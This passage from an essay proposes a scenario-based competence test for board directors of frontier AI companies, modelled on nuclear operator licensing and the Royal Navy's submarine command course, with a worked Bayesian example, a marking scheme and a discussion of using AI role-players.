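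A nominating committee has an easier decision because it has to reject most candidates anyway, and the same modest test is much more useful for choosing among the highest scorers than for removing the lowest. If the committee chose only from the 20 highest scorers, about 10% of its choices would perform badly at a test validity of 0.3 and about 4% at 0.5, compared with 20% if it chose at random.

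The gain from better selection is also larger when people differ widely in how well they do the job, as Schmidt and Hunter (1998) explain in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. On an AI board, one director may accept management's summary while another finds the data missing from it, so a small improvement in selection could be valuable.

All of this assumes a validity of 0.3 or more. For a single decision about a dangerous model, it could be nearer 0.15. The test would then catch about 5 of the 20 people who would get that decision wrong, only one more than chance. A cheap test might still be worth running, but it would do harm if a board trusted the result so much that it stopped arranging fallback plans or talking to the testers directly.

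## How a test for AI directors could be built and marked

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests reactor operators in a replica of their control room, and the Royal Navy tests future submarine captains at sea. Candidates in both tests work as part of a crew, but examiners pass or fail them individually. The published AI crisis exercises don't include individual pass-or-fail decisions. A test for AI directors could use much of both methods, but it would need a different way to decide what counts as a good answer.

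### How the NRC marks a reactor operator

Applicants for a reactor operator's licence take a written examination, carry out a series of separate tasks and then run a simulated plant as a crew while equipment fails. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) explains how examiners mark the simulator scenarios.

Examiners look for "performance deficiencies", which are actions, omissions or statements that fall short of an established standard, such as a plant procedure. They count each one against one or two "rating factors", such as whether the applicant noticed that a component was out of service. Every rating factor starts at 3 points. Examiners usually deduct 1 point for an ordinary deficiency and 2 for a significant one, such as causing an avoidable emergency shutdown. They deduct 3 for a critical deficiency, which is a failure at a critical task, one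 that matters greatly to the safety of the plant and the public.

The examiners then combine the rating factors into a grade for each area of competence, and the applicant generally needs more than 1.8 out of 3 in every area. If an area has two equally weighted factors, one significant deficiency leaves scores of 1 and 3, which average 2.0, and the applicant passes that area. An ordinary deficiency on the other factor would lower the average to 1.5, and the applicant would fail however well they did elsewhere. More than one critical deficiency also means failure, regardless of the grades.

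Several of the detailed rules would work in a boardroom:

- Applicants answer for their mistakes even if a colleague corrects them. The examiners work out what would have happened otherwise. In a board exercise, a candidate who was about to vote without understanding the evidence would lose points even if another director asked the right question in time.
- Needless actions cost points as well as missed ones. An operator who declares a working component out of service has made an error.
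- A critical task needs a measurable limit. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply, so the instruction also needs a point at which it is too late.
- Every critical task must have a "success path", according to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021). Examiners can't fail someone for not doing the impossible.
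- Applicants may pause to think. Examiners can ask questions afterwards to find out whether a delay came from a lack of understanding.

An examiner can recommend a pass or fail that goes against the points, but must justify it in writing and get agreement from NRC headquarters. Detailed rules haven't prevented disputes. In March 2014 a licensing board overturned the staff's refusal of a senior operator's licence, and the NRC revised its simulator marking after a review of the case.

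### What the marks predict

Little evidence shows that these marks predict how operators perform later. *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Operator Licensing and Training* (Rankin, Bolton and colleagues, 1984) justified the simulator examination mostly by analogy, treating it as a work sample and citing results from other occupations. In a 1949 study, for example, a typing test correlated at 0.64 with supervisors' ratings of typists, compared with 0.41 for a written test of clerical skills.

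They also cited surveys in which 98% of the 53 licensing examiners who replied agreed that the simulator material was highly related to an operator's job. Only 51% of the instructors who trained the operators agreed, and 39% were neutral, but 94% of the instructors thought the simulator was the best way to test how someone handles an emergency. These are opinions about whether the test resembles the job, and the examiners were judging their own examination.

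The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to find out whether it could measure how well reactor operators did their jobs and compare that with their examination results. NRC's *Task HF3* shows that it closed this item in 1987 by issuing a supplement to its catalogue of the knowledge and abilities operators need. A catalogue can show that an examination covers the job, but not that operators who do well in the examination go on to run reactors well.

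Canada's nuclear regulator had the same difficulty when it was preparing to introduce simulator tests in 1993. Two of its officials, Turcotte and Vachon, wrote in *Competency Assessment of Reactor Operator Candidates Using Full-Scope Simulators* that nobody had an objective way to tell which licensed operators were good. Automatic systems corrected many problems before an operator's weakness could show, and the country had too few operators for quick statistical checks. Turcotte and Vachon proposed asking experts to rank operators and trainees by competence, then checking whether test scores matched the ranking.

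All of this applies more strongly to AI directors, because there are far fewer of them and a capable safety team can hide a director's weakness for years.

### The submarine command course

The Royal Navy's Submarine Command Course, which naval officers call "Perisher", lasts about five months, mostly in classrooms and simulators, with the last few weeks at sea. An experienced former captain known as Teacher runs the course and judges the students. Five students reached the sea phase in 2021 and three passed, according to the Navy's *Would-be submarine commanders put to the test aboard HMS Artful* (2021). Forces News reports that failure probably ends an officer's career in submarines.

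For *The Franchise of the Deep* (2015), Hennessy and Jinks watched parts of the courses in 2012 and 2013. Students took turns commanding a real submarine while frigates and helicopters hunted it, and the submarine's own captain stepped in if it got into danger.

During one weekend in 2012, a student named Sam Owen steered up a narrowing underwater canyon to photograph a lighthouse. He had no satellite navigation, but the captain did and stopped the run. Owen later said he should have turned back ten minutes earlier. Another student, Neil Botting, hesitated so long that a senior officer thrust a piece of raw steak at him and told him to decide. A third, Andy Reeves, neatly completed a mock operation to lay sensors at the mouth of a Scottish loch. Two weeks later Owen and Botting passed, and Reeves did not. Teacher had watched them command the submarine for weeks, and someone who judged them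 only on those episodes might well have got all three results wrong.

Teacher fails students he considers unsafe, but the senior officers also look for excessive caution. They also add surprises. In 2013 they secretly told a young sailor to lock himself in the radio room with a hostage, and it took an hour and a half to talk him out while the rest of the crew carried on with their tasks. In 2012, Teacher gave away the submarine's position with a smoke grenade because the frigates had lost it and the students weren't under enough stress. Surprises like these are good training, but they mean different students take different tests.

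Neither Hennessy and Jinks nor the Royal Navy describes a marking scale or a comparison between students' results and their later record in command. The standard seems to pass from one captain to the next. For example, Ben Haskins passed the course in 2013 and was Teacher in 2021. The Navy has run the course since 1917, and such a system can preserve either a high standard or a shared mistake for a century.

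### When examiners know the right answer

Both tests are easier to mark because examiners know much of the right answer in advance. A plant procedure specifies what operators should do at a given pressure. A submarine at periscope depth needs about a minute to reach a safe depth, and a frigate at 29 knots covers about 900 metres in that time. If a student lets a frigate come closer than that at full speed, anyone with a stopwatch can see the mistake. Submarine captains also face dilemmas in which, as one senior officer told Hennessy, "sometimes there's no right answer", but even then the examiners know physical facts such as where the seabed is.

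Turcotte and Vachon advise designers to change a scenario if they can't confidently establish the right course of action. In a test for AI directors, following this advice would rule out scenarios with an ambiguous dangerous-capability finding, which are the main reason for having the test.

A better solution is to set the facts in advance and leave the decision open. The designers invent the AI model in the exercise, so they know exactly how reliable its safety tests are, who has doubts and what alternatives exist. Assessors can then mark whether a candidate discovered these facts and used them sensibly, without agreeing on how the candidate should have voted.

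### An exercise for one candidate

The following exercise is an illustration and takes about two hours and twenty minutes. The candidate has just joined the board of Larkfield, a fictional frontier AI developer. The board has to vote on whether to release a model called L-6 on Monday. L-6 might give criminals significant help in shutting down water-treatment plants, which would put it over a threshold in Larkfield's safety framework.

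1. **Reading (45 minutes).** The candidate gets a 20-page file with the evaluation report, the safety framework and the launch plan. Before the tests, an outside panel put the chance that L-6 was over the threshold at 10%. A screening test then came back positive. Management calls this "inconclusive" and recommends release. The file doesn't say how often the test is wrong.
2. **The safety lead (20 minutes).** A trained actor answers questions from a fact sheet. The actor reveals three of the facts only if the candidate asks about them. The screening test detects 80% of dangerous models, but it also flags 30% of safe ones. A more accurate test would take three weeks. In the meantime, Larkfield could release L-6 to vetted customers only. If a question goes beyond the fact sheet, the actor offers to find out later.
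3. **The chief executive (20 minutes).** A second actor argues for release and dismisses the alarm because the test "flags safe models all the time". If the candidate resists, the chief executive mentions a large contract, and then recalls having proposed the candidate for the board. Every candidate who resists faces these two attempts, in this order.
4. **New information (15 minutes).** A news alert reports that a rival will launch a similar model on Friday. Then the candidate receives an email from two of Larkfield's evaluators, who object that managers cut the testing short. They are right about this. They also write that L-6 has an 80% chance of being dangerous, which is wrong. The candidate can call either actor back.
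5. **Vote and reasons (30 minutes).** The candidate votes for a full release, a limited release, a three-week delay or a refusal, with any conditions, and writes down the reasons on a computer without access to AI.
6. **Follow-up questions (10 minutes).** An assessor asks about anything that was unclear.

The two errors are deliberate. Turcotte and Vachon suggested having a crew member make a planned mistake, so that a supervisor who might otherwise just watch has to intervene. In this test, the chief executive and the evaluators each make one, so a candidate can't do well simply by siding with the safety staff.

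### What the test results mean

Of 1,000 models like L-6, 100 would be over the threshold. The screening test would flag 80 of these and 270 of the 900 safe ones, so 80 of the 350 flagged models, or about 23%, would be dangerous. The positive result therefore raises the chance that L-6 is dangerous from 10% to about 23%, but L-6 is still probably safe. The evaluators confused the share of dangerous models that the test flags (80%) with the share of flagged models that are dangerous.

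The three-week test detects 90% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones. Among the 350 models, it would flag 72 of the 80 dangerous ones and 27 of the 270 safe ones. After another positive result, the chance that L-6 is dangerous would be 72 in 99, or about 73%. After a negative result, it would be 8 in 251, or about 3%.

This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. They might not if, for example, both rely on the same questions. Suppose the new test wrongly flagged 40% of the safe models that the screening test had also wrongly flagged. A second positive result would then raise the chance to only 40%. A very good candidate would ask the safety lead how much the tests have in common.

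People who agree on all these figures can still reasonably vote differently, because the decision also depends on how much loss each outcome would cause. Suppose a three-week delay causes Larkfield and its customers a loss of 3 units, and a limited release prevents all the harm. The table gives the expected loss for three choices. "Test first" means delaying for three weeks, then choosing a limited release if the result is positive and a full release if it is negative.

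| Harm if L-6 is dangerous and fully released | Cost of a limited release | Full release now | Limited release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 22.9 | 20 | **10.9** |
| 100 | 5 | 22.9 | **5** | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5 | **2.3** | 5 | 4.6 |

Each row has a different best choice, in bold. Someone who believes water companies could quickly repair the damage might choose the bottom row, and someone who expects deaths would choose one of the others. Assessors can ask candidates to defend these estimates but can't look up the correct ones.

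### Marking what the candidate does

The marking scheme below gives 0 to 3 points for each of five kinds of conduct. For each kind, it describes a 1-point and a 3-point performance. A performance between the two gets 2 points, and one with nothing relevant gets 0.

| Conduct | 3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | Learns, before voting, how often the test is wrong and what better evidence the company could get | Asks only whether the safety lead is worried |
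| Uncertainty stated | Gives a reasonable estimate, in numbers or plain words, and says what would change it | Writes that "some risk remains" |
| Conditions set | Says who must do what by when, and which result would stop the release; adds nothing pointless | Asks for "further testing" |
| Dissent recorded | Puts the evaluators' objection in the minutes, accepts what is right in it and corrects the 80% | Thanks them for raising it |
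| Willingness to delay or approve | Chooses what follows from the stated risks and costs, and says when the opposite choice would be right | Gives reasons that would fit any decision |

The scheme also has two critical failures. The first is voting, whichever way, without having asked how often the screening test is wrong, and the second is leaving the positive result out of the written reasons. A candidate who did both would fail regardless of their total score, as under the NRC's rule. Both failures are clearly defined, and every candidate can avoid them.

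Suppose one candidate votes for the three-week delay. She puts the danger at "about one in four", requires the results to go directly to the board, and asks for the limited release if the test is positive. She records the evaluators' email but misses their error. She gets 3, 3, 3, 2 and 3, for a total of 14.

Another candidate votes for a limited release on Monday. He learns the error rates but writes only that L-6 is "probably safe". He names the engineer who will check customers' use each week and the finding that would end the release, and he corrects the 80%. He scores 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which also total 14.

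A third director refuses the release because "you can't be too careful". She asks neither actor about the test, sets no conditions and writes that the evaluators' 80% settles the matter. She might get 2 or 3 points in total, although she makes the most cautious choice.

### When experts disagree, and when caution is easy

One objection is that experts disagree about such decisions, as they did about Anthropic's Mythos models. Marking directors' conduct rather than their decisions avoids much of this problem, but experts may disagree about conduct too. For example, an expert who thinks a delay would be disastrous may see three conditions as obstruction, while another sees them as the minimum.

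Before using the scheme, the designers can test whether assessors favour candidates who agree with them. They could recruit ten experts who would release L-6 and ten who would delay it, and have all of them mark the same recorded performances. If the first group gives candidates who voted for release an average of 12 points and the second group gives them 8, the scheme is partly measuring agreement with the assessor. Comparing the two groups' marks row by row would show which descriptions need rewriting. Some disagreement would probably remain, in which case a panel should include assessors from both sides.

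The scheme could also reward caution for its own sake, because asking questions, setting conditions and recording dissent all slow decisions down. Deducting points for needless conditions helps, just as the NRC penalises needless declarations. But the best safeguard, as with Carter Racing, is to give each candidate related cases with different facts. In one, the outside panel puts the danger at 1%, and a positive result on the same screening test raises it to only about 2.6%. The better test would take six months, and a limited release would cut off hospitals that depend on the product. In another, the better test has already come back positive, and the danger is 73%. Candidates who make the same choice in every case should lose points, under willingness to approve if they always delay and under willingness to delay if they always release.

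The NRC is more forgiving of caution. If an operator lowers the reactor's power in a controlled way as a conservative response to an event, examiners don't treat the reduction as a significant deficiency. This makes sense at a power plant, where low power is usually safe and does little harm for a few hours. A frontier AI developer doesn't always have an equivalent low-harm option. Larkfield has the limited release only because somebody prepared it.

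### How many scenarios and assessors

One exercise is not enough, and adding a second assessor helps much less than adding a second scenario. Suppose 30% of the variation in candidates' scores comes from their general level of judgment, 50% from how well each handles that particular scenario and 20% from the assessor. The reliability of the average score, as a measure of general judgment, would then be:

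| Scenarios | One assessor for each | Two assessors for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The percentages are guesses, though they fit the finding from assessment centres that performance varies a great deal between exercises. Six scenarios seem a reasonable compromise. Two assessors are still worth having, because a rejected candidate will want to know that more than one person agreed with the decision. They should score separately from recordings before they discuss the candidate. In 2021 the NRC dropped its option to record operating tests, but Turcotte and Vachon wanted recordings because operators act and speak too fast for examiners to follow. They also called for different teams of examiners to mark the same performance, and thought it might take years to collect enough tests for a meaningful figure.

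Choosing the six scenarios requires a list of what directors have to deal with. The NRC developed separate guidance for examinations at newer kinds of reactor because its existing examinations reflect the work at conventional plants. For AI directors, the list might include an ambiguous finding, a rushed launch, a warning from junior staff, a safeguard that only seems to work, a chief executive who withholds information, and a false alarm.

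Somebody who hasn't seen the scenarios should try them first. Turcotte and Vachon found that examiners badly underestimate how long a candidate will need because they know the content too well. The scenarios also become less useful as candidates tell each other about them. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operator exams, if a scenario's main emergency has appeared in either of the plant's last two exams, the designers must alter it or the events around it enough to change what the operators have to do.

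The test would be a minor expense for a frontier AI developer. Six exercises of this length take 14 hours, or two days. If two actors and two assessors are present throughout and marking takes another 12 hours, each candidate needs 68 hours of other people's time, which costs about $10,000 at $150 an hour. If each scenario took 300 hours to write and try out, a set of six would cost another $270,000, or $13,500 per candidate for 20 candidates. These figures are only illustrative, but the expense would still be minor if it were several times higher. Finding 20 candidates a year would be harder, so several companies would probably have to share the scenarios, which would make leaks more likely.

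### AI role-players

AI models could play the safety lead and the chief executive for much less money. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, have tried something similar with Snow Globe, a system that uses language models to run wargames in which players can do anything they like. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that it can play allies or opponents, invent new events in response to players' moves, judge the outcome and play whole games by itself.

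In a game in April 2025, six people worked with AI assistants that had assigned characters, such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor". Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said the assistants had helped them or their team. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so perhaps only four people answered. The game tested whether the assistants were useful, not whether an AI can put pressure on a candidate fairly.

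In earlier trials, the developers found that a small model called Mistral 7B often drifted towards diplomacy even when this didn't fit its character. A larger model did so less. If an AI chief executive gave in after one polite refusal, the test would be easy for that candidate but might be harder for the next. Newer models probably stay in character better, but designers should check. They could have the AI play the chief executive 50 times against the same scripted candidate and count how often it backs down or reveals something that isn't on the fact sheet.

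Brennan and colleagues welcome the tendency of language models to invent plausible details, because it lets a wargame go in directions that nobody planned. In a test, this tendency is a serious flaw because candidates could be given different facts. For example, the model playing the AI safety lead might tell only one candidate that a university had already confirmed the danger.

For now, AI seems most useful before the test. Designers could run a scenario hundreds of times to find gaps in the fact sheet, and candidates could practise on cases that the assessors won't use. Human actors should play the chief executive in the test itself, because people may find it easier to refuse a machine than a person sitting opposite them. No research seems to have tested this with directors. If an AI does take part, the model shouldn't come from the candidate's prospective employer or one of its rivals.

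### Who should run the test

| Who runs it | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The board's nominating committee | Knows the company and which skills the board lacks | May prefer someone who won't cause trouble, and can ignore the result |
| Outside trustees with power to appoint directors | Don't depend on the chief executive for their seats | May lack technical staff, and have authority at only one company |
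| A regulator | Can apply the same standard to every company and refuse a candidate | Needs a new law, must withstand appeals, and may be slow to update scenarios |

Companies and outsiders can also divide the work. American nuclear plants may write their own operating tests, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the tests, sends its own examiners and decides who passes. A frontier AI developer could supply realistic evaluation reports, while outsiders choose the scenarios, hire the actors and mark the results. The NRC also has a different person check each examiner's recommendation, which is worth copying.

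Any of these bodies could use the results to reject candidates, to set conditions or for training. Rejection is the hardest use to justify, because a test of modest validity excludes many people who would have been acceptable. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to candidates who committed both critical failures in several scenarios, and if candidates had the right to see their marks and appeal.

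Setting conditions makes sense when a candidate lacks knowledge. For example, a candidate who confused the two percentages could take a short course in probability and then attempt a new case. If a candidate found the right facts but gave way to the chief executive, it is probably better to watch them in more scenarios before deciding.

The test would be easiest to introduce as training, because nobody's job would depend on the marks. Serving directors could take it every year, discuss it with the assessors and help to correct unrealistic details. Preparing for tests can also expose problems in the organisation. In Canada, preparing for simulator tests led power stations to define control-room roles more clearly and to rewrite procedures that had given operators too little guidance. At an AI developer, the Larkfield exercise might reveal that nobody on the real board knows how often the company's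 own screening test is wrong.
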